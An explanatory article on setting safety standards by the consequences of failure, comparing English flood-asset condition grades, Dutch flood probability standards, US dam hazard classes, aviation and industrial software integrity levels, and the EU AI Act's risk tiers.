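# Setting minimum standards by the consequences of failure, from flood defences to AI systems

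## What a minimum condition grade is and how it depends on the consequences of failure

Consequence-based standard setting means requiring more of a structure or machine when its failure would do more harm. Managers of public infrastructure have worked this way for decades. A flood wall in front of a town and an earth bank beside a field may hold back the same river, but the owner of the wall has to keep it in better repair because a breach there would flood houses rather than crops. Lawmakers and AI companies now do something similar by sorting AI systems into categories, partly by the harm the systems could do, and attaching heavier duties to some categories than to others. English flood management is a good example to learn from because its standards and inspection grades are public and the structures are easy to picture.

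Engineers call each such structure an asset, a word that covers walls, embankments, pumping stations, weirs and culverts (covered channels that carry water under a road or building). England has about 238,000 assets with a flood or coastal purpose, according to *F2*, an indicator from Defra, the UK government's environment department. Owners of riverside land maintain 162,000 of them. Nobody could afford to keep all these assets as good as new, so someone has to decide how much deterioration is acceptable for each one.

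### The two parts of a standard of service

Managers write that decision into a standard of service, which in an asset management plan usually has two parts. The first is a measurable performance specification, such as the height of a wall or the flow a pump must move. The second is a minimum condition grade, the worst state of repair the asset may reach before its manager has to act. Both matter because a wall can be the right height but badly cracked.

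Official definitions are looser. In *Capital grant eligible investment* (2026), the Environment Agency, which oversees flood risk in England, defines the standard of service as the "attributes and services" of flood and erosion management that an asset's design performance must secure over time. This definition contains no condition grade. The agency treats condition separately, as an indicator of how well an asset will perform, and is moving to a fuller indicator that it calls asset health. It also says that an owner may not need to refurbish an asset that has lost part of its design performance but still provides a tolerable service.

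The standard of protection is easy to confuse with the condition grade, but it is the level of flood risk that engineers designed the asset to withstand. The agency gives the example of a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such flood is about 26%. The condition grade describes the asset's current state, so a wall with a 1% standard of protection may be in excellent repair or close to collapse.

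### The five condition grades

Inspectors grade English flood assets from 1 to 5, mostly by looking at them. The Environment Agency's *Flood risk asset maintenance and inspection* (2025) gives these definitions, slightly shortened here:

| Grade | Rating | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very good | Cosmetic defects with no effect on performance |
| 2 | Good | Minor defects that will not reduce overall performance |
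| 3 | Fair | Defects that could reduce performance |
| 4 | Poor | Defects that could worsen and significantly reduce performance; further investigation required |
| 5 | Very poor | Severe defects causing significant or complete performance failure |

Lower grades mean better condition, so a stricter minimum is a lower number. The important difference is between grade 2, where the inspector is confident that the defects do not affect how well the asset works, and grade 3, where the inspector lacks that confidence. A manager who sets the minimum at 3 rather than 2 accepts that doubt.

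Most assets have several parts, and the grade has to combine them. Bown, Chatterton and Purcell (2014), in *Asset performance tools*, a guide to inspection that the Environment Agency commissioned, describe the agency's method. The inspector grades each part and gives it a weight from 1, for a part with no role in flood defence, to 9, for a part whose failure would bring down the whole asset. The overall grade is the weighted average:

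overall grade = sum of (weight × grade) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose an embankment has one critical part with weight 9 at grade 4, and two lesser parts with weight 3 at grade 2. The average is (36 + 6 + 6) ÷ 15 = 3.2, which rounds to 3 and would pass a minimum of 3. The embankment still fails under the agency's method, because an asset is below the minimum if any part with weight 9 is below it. Bown and colleagues add that inspectors did not apply the weights reliably in day-to-day work.

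### Four assets and four minimum grades

A small flood scheme shows how the minimum varies. The figures are illustrative, but a manager would set them out the same way in a plan.

| Asset | Performance specification | Minimum grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood wall | 5.2 m high for the first 540 m, then 5.1 m | 3 | Urban area behind it |
| Culverts under a rural road | Carry 30 m³ of water per second without backing up | 4 | Traffic has other routes |
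| Pumping station | Pump 12 m³ per second while high tide stops the land draining, about four hours | 2 | No backup |
| Weir (a low barrier across a river) | Hold the water upstream at 3.6 m or more | 5 | Failure matters little |

The wall and the weir have different minimum grades because the consequences of their failure differ in severity. A common rule of thumb gives a minimum of 2 or 3 to a defence whose failure would flood a town to a depth of one metre, and 4 or 5 to a bank that protects only farmland. The weir's minimum of 5 sets no real limit, since 5 is the bottom of the scale. It also fits poorly with the weir's specification, because a weir at grade 5 may well have stopped holding the water at 3.6 m. In effect, the manager has specified what the weir should do but decided not to pay to guarantee it.

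The culverts and the pumping station differ in redundancy, meaning spare capacity that takes over when something fails. If a culvert collapses and closes the road, drivers can take another route. If the pumps stop at high tide, nothing else removes the water, and at full capacity they would have moved about 173,000 cubic metres in those four hours. The station therefore has the strictest grade in the scheme, stricter even than the wall in front of the houses. A second set of pumps could justify relaxing it. Other routes justify a looser grade for the culverts only because a failure would affect nothing but the road. A culvert that would send water into a street if it blocked would need a stricter grade, however many other roads there were.

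The speed of failure can then move the grade in either direction. If an asset would fail slowly and its owner can watch it happening, a minimum of 4 may be enough even if severity alone would suggest 2 or 3. If it would fail suddenly, the minimum should be stricter. Slow failure gives a maintenance crew time to repair the defect, which makes complete failure less likely. It also gives people time to leave, which makes failure less harmful.

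### How English practice compares

Official guidance follows similar reasoning. Bown and colleagues call the limit of what is acceptable the "target condition", and advise managers to set one for each asset "taking into account risks and consequences", which is slightly broader than considering consequences alone. For river channels and culverts, they advise managers to first assess the consequences, then study how the water behaves, consider the environment, decide on an acceptable target, and tell the inspectors what it is. In one example, the overgrown side of a river channel might rate grade 4. They suggest that the channel might still meet its target because a strip of land more than five metres wide separates it from the flood embankment, so decay at the water's edge would not weaken the embankment.

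In practice, the agency used a narrower range of target grades than the scheme above implies. *Improving performance targets for flood defence assets* (Flikweert and Simm, 2009) describes over 10,000 km of raised defences in England and Wales that the agency managed to minimum condition grades. By 2014, according to Bown and colleagues, the agency's target was grade 3 for most assets and grade 2 in some specific cases, so the consequences of failure usually moved the target by one grade or not at all.

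A stricter grade costs more to maintain. The Environment Agency's *FCRM Assets* (flood and coastal risk management) sets out maintenance regimes, with estimated costs, for the same type of asset at different target grades. A timber wall at target 2 needs repairs every year, and the total cost is £355 to £1,020 per kilometre per year where crews clear vegetation by hand. At target 3 the cost falls to between £135 and £695. At target 4 it is between nothing and £215, with repairs about once in three years at most. These are old prices. The ranges also overlap, so a difficult site at target 3 can cost more than an easy one at target 2. For walls made of gabions, which are wire baskets full of stones, the agency offers only one regime, at target 4, so a manager who needs grade 2 presumably has to build a different kind of wall.

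When an asset drops below its target condition, Defra treats this as a sign that work is needed. According to the government's *F2b* figures, 92.6% of assets in high-consequence systems were at or above the required condition in 2023/24. Defra also says that an asset below target does not present a risk of failure, because the agency takes precautions such as more frequent inspection. That seems too strong, because an extra inspection may catch a defect earlier but does not strengthen the asset.

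### Likelihood of failure and consequence of failure

Everything above relies on keeping two quantities apart. The likelihood of failure is the chance that an asset fails in a given period, and it depends on the asset's condition, its design and the floods it has to face. The consequence of failure is the harm that follows if it does fail, and it depends mostly on what lies in the way of the water. Bown and colleagues give the usual formula:

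risk = probability × consequence

A dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, whose failure would do £100 million of damage, has an expected loss of £10,000 a year. A dam with a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, whose failure would do £1 million of damage, has the same expected loss. The risk is equal, but the consequences of failure differ by a factor of a hundred. Repairs that halved the chance of failure at either dam would halve its risk but not change the consequences.

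The formula also shows why the minimum grade should depend on the consequences of failure. To keep risk tolerable, the probability of failure has to be lower where the consequences are greater, and condition is one factor in that probability that maintenance crews can change. Some authorities use this reasoning to set numerical standards for dikes and dams. A condition grade is less precise because it is a visual rating, not a probability, and how well it predicts failure has to be tested against evidence.

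A consequence class groups assets whose failure would do similarly severe harm, however likely that failure is. Bown and colleagues reproduce the matrix that the Environment Agency used to assign these classes. It combines the property and land at stake with the danger to people, including how much warning they would have that the asset was failing. Areas of dense housing or industry are always in the high class. Areas of medium density range from low, where the risk to life is negligible, to high, where people would have little or no warning. Places with almost no buildings are low, or medium if there would be little or no warning. The agency used these classes, together with a separate rating for the probability of failure, to decide how often to inspect assets. "Condition below target" is listed as raising the probability rating but not the consequence class.

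Under the *Reservoirs Act 1975*, the regulator may designate a large raised reservoir as "high-risk" if it thinks an uncontrolled release of water could endanger human life. The Environment Agency's *Reservoirs* guidance warns owners that the label does not mean the reservoir is likely to fail. The owner of a high-risk reservoir must always have a supervising engineer, must have an independent engineer inspect it at least every ten years, and commits an offence by missing the deadline for safety work the engineer has recommended. Other large reservoirs have fewer requirements.

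American dam regulators classify dams by "hazard potential", meaning the consequences of failure. *Hazard Potential*, from Hawaii's land department (DLNR), puts a dam in the high category if its failure would probably kill at least one person, and states that the category reflects neither the dam's current condition nor its likelihood of failure. FEMA (2020), the US federal emergency agency, counted 14,726 high-hazard dams among the 87,359 in the national inventory in 2013. That is about one dam in six, but the figure does not show how many were likely to fail.

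A dam's class excludes its present condition for a practical reason. If good repair moved a dam into a lower class, its owner would have to do less maintenance, and the dam would then decay until it moved back up. The requirement therefore has to depend on something that the owner's upkeep does not change. New houses below a dam can still raise its class, even if the dam itself has not changed.

### Four terms from AI

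An AI *model* is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its developers run large amounts of text, images or measurements through it and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are good enough. A program that learns to forecast river levels from rainfall records is a model, and so is the much larger program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Developers cannot tell how a large model will behave in every situation by reading its numbers, so they rely heavily on testing.

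A *general-purpose model* is one that people can use for many different tasks, most of which its developer did not choose. Unlike the river forecaster, which does one job, a large language model can draft a letter, write software, answer a medical question or operate other programs, and users keep finding new uses for it after release.

A *deployment* is one AI system in use for a stated purpose, with its users, safeguards and surroundings. Suppose a council uses a language model to summarise letters about planning applications, and an official checks each summary against the letter. A water company uses the same model to decide when to open a sluice gate at night, with nobody on duty. These are separate deployments, and a mistake would do far more harm in the second.

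A *tier* is a category in an AI law or company policy that carries its own set of requirements. The high-risk label for reservoirs also carries requirements, but unlike that label, a tier is not necessarily a consequence class. Rule-makers may base tiers on a system's purpose, a model's capabilities, or the amount of computing used to train it. These may correspond to the severity of a failure closely, loosely or hardly at all.

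### Why general-purpose models are a hard case

The flood manager's questions apply fairly easily to a single deployment. One can ask who would be harmed if the sluice-gate system made a bad decision, how badly, whether anything would take over, and how soon somebody would notice. The answers might justify a stricter minimum for that system than for the council's summaries.

A general-purpose model is more like a pump in a manufacturer's catalogue. The manufacturer can measure the pump's flow and test how long it runs, but cannot say what would happen if it stopped, because that depends on whether the buyer installs it in a garden pond or in the only pumping station protecting a town. The consequences of a model's failure are even harder to predict, because a pump only moves water and people would install it in a limited number of places. A flood manager can start from a map of the land that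 would flood, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no equivalent at release, and anything it draws up will go out of date as people find new uses.

Redundancy is also harder to judge for AI systems. Two pumping stations back each other up only if they are unlikely to stop for the same reason. Two AI deployments that share a model may share its faults, so one can fail just when people need it to replace the other. Adding up the harm from each deployment separately would miss this. It is an open question whether anyone can measure a model's consequences of failure before its uses are known, or only those of one deployment at a time.

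## Calculating a required standard from the consequences

English flood managers choose target grades largely by judgement. Dutch law sets a maximum annual probability of flooding for each stretch of flood defence, and officials calculated most of these limits from the estimated consequences of a flood. The calculations are short enough to follow by hand, and they show which facts about the consequences affect the standard.

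About 60% of the Netherlands could flood, and a storm surge in 1953 killed 1,836 people there. The standards that followed were water levels that dikes had to withstand. In South Holland, this was a level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a year. These standards described the load on a dike but mostly left out its strength, so they missed failures such as seepage that washes sand out from underneath. Since January 2017 the standards have limited the probability of flooding, which depends on both load and strength. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), a guide by the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, whose specialists advise the government, describes 234 segments of defence, on average 15 km long, with limits from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 1,000,000. The limits are grouped into classes, and most neighbouring classes differ by a factor of about three.

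This limit serves the same purpose as a minimum condition grade in England, but it doesn't rate a defence's state of repair. Engineers still have to work out what height, width and soil strength would meet it.

### From the risk of death to the probability of flooding

The basic Dutch rule is that nobody living behind a primary defence should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. A flood kills someone only if the defence fails, the person is still in the area, and the water proves fatal. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the individual risk:

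individual risk = probability of flooding × (1 − evacuation fraction) × mortality

The evacuation fraction is the share of people who leave before the flood, and mortality is the chance of death for somebody who stays. Setting the individual risk at or below the acceptable limit and rearranging gives the standard:

required probability of flooding ≤ acceptable individual risk ÷ (mortality × (1 − evacuation fraction))

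In an area where the water would kill 1% of those present and 90% of residents would get out, the limit is 0.00001 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.01, or 1 in 100 a year. In a small, deep polder (low land enclosed by dikes) where the water would kill 10% and nobody would get out, the limit is 0.00001 ÷ (0.1 × 1) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Mortality | Nobody evacuated | 90% evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
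| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

A textbook chapter, *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, sets out the same steps but lists 1 in 10,000 for a mortality of 0.01 and 90% evacuation, although its own formula gives 1 in 100 for those values.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 is a political choice with some reasoning behind it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, starts from a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, roughly what young men face in traffic. It then multiplies that risk by a factor for how voluntary and beneficial the activity is. Mountain climbing gets a factor of 100 and living near a chemical plant 0.01. Flooding gets 0.1, which gives the limit of 1 in 100,000, because people do not choose the risk but do gain something from living in a prosperous delta. Constant exposure to that yearly risk would shorten an average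 life by about 11 days.

Segment 43-5, which protects part of the Betuwe, a low-lying region between branches of the Rhine, shows how directly the inputs affect the legal standard. Analysts estimated mortality in its most dangerous neighbourhood at about 7.6%, then raised the figure to 29% to allow for floods arriving through other segments. They assumed that 56% of people would leave. The formula then gives 0.00001 ÷ (0.29 × 0.44), or about 1 in 12,800, and the legal standard became 1 in 10,000. Deltares' *Veranderingen in inzichten en gegevens gerelateerd aan de normering* (2024), a review of the standards by a Dutch water research institute, found the higher mortality figure unjustified because the analysts had treated the segments as independent, although the same high river threatens them all, and had overlooked that some of the others already had stricter standards. With 7.6% the formula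 gives about 1 in 3,300. In January 2026 the government announced that it intended to relax the standard to 1 in 3,000, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament.

### Where the mortality and evacuation figures come from

To estimate mortality, analysts simulate a breach and record how deep the water gets, how fast it rises and how fast it flows. Where the flow close to the breach is deep and violent, they assume that everyone present dies. Elsewhere they estimate mortality from curves, which climb steeply with depth where the water rises by more than four metres an hour. Most of the data behind the curves come from the 1953 flood, when many people died in collapsing houses. Deltares thinks the curves probably overstate mortality today, since modern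 concrete homes rarely collapse, although more people now live in dangerous places.

The evacuation figures rely even more on judgement. Experts estimated the chance that the authorities would order people out four, three, two or one days ahead, or get no warning at all, and traffic models were used to estimate how many would escape in each case. For the upper river area, an average of 76% would escape, after allowing for the tenth of residents who would refuse to leave. The government cautiously used the bottom of the experts' range, 56%. This raises the share of people assumed to be caught in the flood from 24% to 44%, which makes the required probability 1.8 times stricter. Around the tidal rivers near Rotterdam, the corresponding evacuation figure was 8%, because the main danger there is a storm barrier unexpectedly failing to close, and the roads could not get everybody out in time.

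The Wadden islands, off the north coast, have high dunes within walking distance, but analysts had assumed that nobody would evacuate because nobody could count on reaching the mainland before a storm. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Bromet, De Hoop and colleagues (2026) asked the minister about plans to relax the islands' standards, and the minister answered that experts considered an evacuation rate of 50–60% realistic. People who shelter upstairs inside the flooded area still do not count as evacuated.

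The proposed standard for the island of Schiermonnikoog drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Evacuation explains only part of this tenfold change, because moving 55% of people out of danger relaxes the formula by a factor of only 2.2. Deltares also removed a doubling of mortality that had been wrongly applied to allow for floods from both the North Sea and the Wadden Sea. Newer flood simulations and rounding to the legal classes presumably account for the rest. The minister insisted that residents' protection was not changing, since the limit of 1 in 100,000 still applied. Islanders could fairly reply that they would be relying on an evacuation estimate instead of a stronger dike. A second *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), sent in June, promised to weigh the islands' emergency plans and their costs at the end of the year, before the change became law.

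### When many people share a small risk

The individual limit doesn't depend on how many people are at risk, so a hamlet and a city with the same mortality and evacuation would get the same standard. TU Delft gives the example of a car model where each car has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century; if it sells 10 million, the toll is 100 deaths a year. Each car is equally safe in both cases, and a buyer might reasonably accept the risk in either, but a government probably would not accept 100 deaths a year.

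Those 100 deaths would come in separate accidents. Suppose instead that all 10 million cars shared a fault that appeared once a century and killed 10,000 people at once. The risk per car and the average yearly toll would be the same, so a regulator who looked only at averages would miss the difference. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault makes many units fail together.

Societal risk is the probability of accidents that kill many people. Analysts draw it as an FN curve, which plots, for each number of deaths n, the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least n people. A regulator can require the curve to stay under a limit line:

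probability of n or more deaths ≤ C ÷ n^α

C is the highest acceptable probability of an accident with at least one death, and α determines how quickly the limit tightens as the death toll rises. An accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times less likely if α = 1, and a hundred times less likely if α = 2. The Dutch line for chemical plants uses C = 0.001 and α = 2, so the highest acceptable probability per year is 1 in 100,000 for accidents with ten or more deaths and 1 in 10 million for accidents with a hundred or more. Authorities treat the line as a reference and may allow higher risks if they give reasons.

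The choice of α = 2 is debatable. An accident that kills ten people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year causes an average of one death every 10,000 years. One that kills a hundred people and has a 1 in 10 million chance causes an average of one every 100,000 years. A regulator who uses α = 2 therefore demands more effort to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one. TU Delft justifies this on the grounds that the public minds large accidents more, and Deltares describes the Dutch test as a guard against social disruption. Someone who thinks every death should count equally would choose α = 1.

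Another way to express the aversion to large accidents is to add a penalty for variation in the death toll. TU Delft compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person with a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 people. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. The Dutch advisory committee that proposed this test added three standard deviations to the expected toll, which gives about 0.31 for the frequent small accident and 3.01 for the rare large one.

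Applied to about 100 Dutch flood areas, the committee's method gives a limit line with C = 0.11 and α = 2. This limits the probability of a flood that would kill 100 people to about 1 in 90,000 a year, and of one that would kill 1,000 people to about 1 in 9 million. For a polder with a mortality of 0.1 and no evacuation, the individual risk limit allows a flood probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, whatever the population. Above about 33 deaths, the societal limit is stricter.

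The government applied the idea less strictly. Analysts drew an FN curve for the whole country, assuming every defence met the standards from the other two tests. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, the probability of a flood with at least 10,000 deaths would be about 1 in 100,000 a year, which the analysts judged low enough. The government then made the standard one class stricter for six segments in the south-west, where a single flood could kill unusually many people.

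### Weighing the cost of protection

Cost-benefit analysis looks for the probability of flooding at which the cost of strengthening a dike plus the remaining expected damage is lowest. Suppose that each tenfold reduction in the probability costs K, a flood does damage S, and V converts a yearly loss into a present value. After x tenfold reductions from a starting probability P₀, the total cost is:

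total cost = K × x + V × S × P₀ × 10^(−x)

The minimum lies where a little more strengthening costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents. In terms of the remaining probability P, this is where 1 ÷ P = 2.3 × V × S ÷ K. The Dutch analysts used a formula of the same shape, with a factor that they took from a more detailed model:

1 ÷ P = 38 × S ÷ K

At their discount rate of 5.5%, the simple version would give a factor of about 42, which is close. The damage S is an estimate for 2050 that allows for economic growth and includes €6.7 million for each death and €12,500 for each person affected.

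At Belfeld, a village on the Meuse, a flood would affect 59 people and do €7 million of damage in total. Making the one-kilometre dike ten times safer would cost €3 million. The formula gives 38 × 7 ÷ 3, or about 89, which means a standard of about 1 in 89. Dutch law sets an alert value for each segment, at which planning for reinforcement can begin, and a looser lower limit that the defence must always meet. For Belfeld these would have been 1 in 100 and 1 in 30. But the government had decided that no primary defence should have a lower limit looser than 1 in 100, so Belfeld got more protection than any of the calculations justified.

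The resulting standard depends heavily on economic assumptions such as the discount rate. Deltares calculated that lowering it from 5.5% to 2.25%, the rate that Dutch officials later adopted, would tighten an economic optimum of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400. Slower expected growth would bring the optimum back to roughly 1 in 2,000.

For most segments, the strictest of the three results became the standard. Individual risk set the standard for about a third of the segments. Under this rule, a few people in a remote polder keep their basic protection even if it costs more than it saves, and a city gets more than the basic level. Officials also allowed for damage that the tests measured poorly. *Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland* (2016), the official background report, names the gas network in Groningen and the nuclear power station at Borssele as sites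 whose failure would have national consequences.

The calculated standards are less exact than they look. Total costs barely change if a dike's probability of flooding is two to four times higher or lower than the economic optimum. In *Advies aan DGWB inzake evaluatie normen primaire waterkeringen*, the expertise network ENW agreed that the government should reconsider a standard only if the calculated requirement changes by at least a factor of three, partly because smaller differences fall within the uncertainty of the cost-benefit analysis. In *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences*, den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok (2025) recalculated the economic optimum for 73 segments with an updated version of a 1950s method and found good agreement. This gives some support to the optimisation but cannot show that the estimates of damage are right.

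### American dams: three classes and a design flood

American dam regulators sort dams into three consequence classes and mostly avoid this calculation. A dam's class determines its design flood, which is the largest flood it must be able to pass safely. *Hazard Potential Classification*, a guide from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, gives the federal definitions. Failure of a low-hazard dam would probably kill nobody and would mainly damage the owner's property. Failure of a significant-hazard dam would also probably kill nobody, but it could cause wider economic or environmental damage or cut off essential services. Failure of a high-hazard dam would probably kill somebody.

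FEMA's *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* is the federal guide to choosing the flood a dam must be able to pass. For a low-hazard dam, this is typically the flood with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in any year. For a high-hazard dam, it is usually the probable maximum flood, the runoff from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions reasonably possible in the area. The US Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet *EP 1165-2-1* reserves this standard for structures "where failure cannot be tolerated".

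Engineers estimate the probable maximum flood from physical limits on rainfall and runoff, not from the number of people downstream, and they don't first choose an acceptable probability. A dam whose failure would kill two people can therefore face the same requirement as one whose failure would kill 20,000. The advantage is that engineers only need to establish whether a death is probable, so a large error in the expected death toll makes no difference if that answer stays the same. The disadvantage is that the requirement jumps sharply at the boundary, where one new house can move a dam into the high class. A design flood also covers only one cause of failure, much like the old Dutch water levels, so regulators need separate rules for seepage, earthquakes and faulty gates. A report from the National Academies Press describes a third approach, closer to the Dutch method, in which engineers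 analyse the risks downstream and sometimes weigh them against the cost of prevention.

The two countries also treat evacuation differently. A Dutch polder that 90% of people can leave in time may have a standard ten times looser than one that nobody can leave. The American definitions give no credit for evacuation, on the grounds that emergency procedures "should not be a substitute for appropriate design". The American rule costs more where people would get away, but it protects them if the warning comes late, and a dam's class does not depend on the quality of the local emergency plan.

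### Software: a level of rigour instead of a failure rate

Software fails when it meets a situation that its developers handled wrongly, not because it cracks or wears out, so nobody can calculate how often it will fail from the strength of its parts. Aviation and industrial standards still start from the consequences of failure, but for software they use those consequences to set a required level of care.

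In aviation, engineers first ask what the worst effect on the aircraft would be if a function failed. For large passenger aircraft, regulators set a target probability for each severity of effect. Under the standard DO-178C, software is then assigned a level from A to E, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Worst effect of failure | Target for the system, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
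|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: would normally destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

The probability applies to the whole system, and engineers can estimate it for hardware from records of how often parts fail. They do not try to prove it for the software by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The level determines how rigorously the developers must write requirements, trace each piece of code back to them and test it, and how many of the checks someone independent must do.

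Suppose a program opens a sluice gate if the river is high and the pump is off, or if an operator presses a button. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of each decision, open and closed. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. If a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the program might well pass the level C tests, but it would be much less likely to pass the level A tests.

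IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels. For functions that run continuously, level 1 means a dangerous failure rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour and level 4 means a rate below 1 in 100 million. In one common method, assessors choose the level by considering how severe the harm would be, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could get out of the way and how often the hazard would arise. For software, the standard lists development and checking techniques and recommends them more strongly at higher levels.

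The weak point in both standards is the step from rigour to reliability. More careful development probably leaves fewer dangerous faults, but nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Both standards also depend on the initial judgement of how severe a failure would be. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In 2018 and 2019 two crews could not regain control, and 346 people died. The assumption about pilots had lowered the estimated consequences, as expected evacuation does in the Dutch formula.

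### What each method needs to know

| Method | Facts needed about the consequences | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch individual risk | Chance of death in each neighbourhood and the share of people who leave in time | Highest probability of flooding |
| Dutch societal risk | Number of deaths in each possible flood, across the country | A limit that tightens as the toll rises |
| Dutch cost-benefit | All damage in money, including deaths and growth to 2050 | The cheapest probability of flooding overall, given the cost of strengthening |
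| US dam class | Whether a death is probable, and whether losses reach beyond the owner | Design flood |
| Aviation software level | Worst effect on the aircraft and the people aboard | Rigour of development and checking |
| Industrial integrity level | Severity, time spent in danger and the chance of escape | Target failure rate for the system and techniques for the software |

The dam and aviation classes need far less detail than the Dutch formulas, but assigning one still requires knowing where the dam stands or what the software controls. Suppliers of software components often do not know how their components will be used. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, such a supplier can assume a use, work out the integrity level it would require, develop the component to that level and write the assumptions down. The carmaker must then check the assumptions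 against the actual car, and if they do not hold, somebody has to change the component or the design around it. The supplier never measures the consequences of failure, because only the carmaker knows enough about the component's use.

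## How AI rules sort systems and models into tiers

A supplier of car software may not know how its product will be used, but it can assume a use and leave the carmaker to check the assumption. AI rule-makers have dealt with the same uncertainty about use in two ways. Some sort systems by use, so the same model can bring heavy duties in a hospital and none in a video game. Others sort models, or the companies that develop them, before anyone knows all the uses.

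### The EU's categories of use

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly sorts AI systems by how they are used. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, an official summary, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or reading employees' emotions at work. High-risk uses include recruitment, lending and medical diagnosis, and companies must meet strict requirements before selling systems for these purposes. For limited-risk uses such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes no duties for spam filters, video games and most other systems.

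*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts only three levels, because legal scholars have argued that limited risk is not a separate one. The duties can indeed overlap, since a chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to meet the high-risk requirements and also tell applicants that it is a chatbot.

*Article 6*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the amended text, sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The first is for products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and an outside body has to assess the product before sale. The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such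 as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections.

In July 2026 EU legislators clarified what counts as a safety component. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, a system that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't count, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety does. Software that assigns lift cars to floors to shorten the queue would normally fall outside the definition, but it would be included if a fault in it could open the doors onto an empty shaft. This part of the Act resembles the hazard classes for dams because it considers what a failure would do, not how likely one is. But it has only two categories, so a component that could injure one passenger is treated the same as one that could kill fifty.

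An AI system's tier depends heavily on how its provider describes it. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* gives companies a checklist, whose early steps are to decide whether the software is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. The provider defines that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. While a dam engineer can go and see who lives downstream, a regulator classifying an AI system starts from the provider's own description.

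A provider may also conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. This exemption covers systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. A tool that files job applications by date might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not. Listed systems that profile people, for example by using personal data to judge their reliability or performance at work, are always high-risk. A provider that uses the exemption must register the system and write down its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see.

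### What the EU requires, and when

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and technical documents, explain the system to its users and make human oversight possible. They must also achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, and declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum figure for accuracy, so a hiring system that wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants and one that rejects 20% could both comply, provided each company declared its figure and could defend it as appropriate.

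Technical standards might make "appropriate" more definite. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them in May 2023, but they missed the deadline of August 2025. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate, drawing on "reasonably practicable" precautions in safety regulation. Such tests would help a court decide whether a company had tried hard enough, but would not specify how well the system must work.

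None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The main date had been 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators blamed the delay on late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, so most requirements for AI in machines will come through machinery law by August 2028.

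A system already on the market when the requirements start is exempt, as are later copies of the same model, until its design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it to new employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. By contrast, the minimum grade for a flood wall applies to old walls as well as new ones.

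Other parts of the Act kept their dates. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, the amendments did not suspend the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models, and most transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

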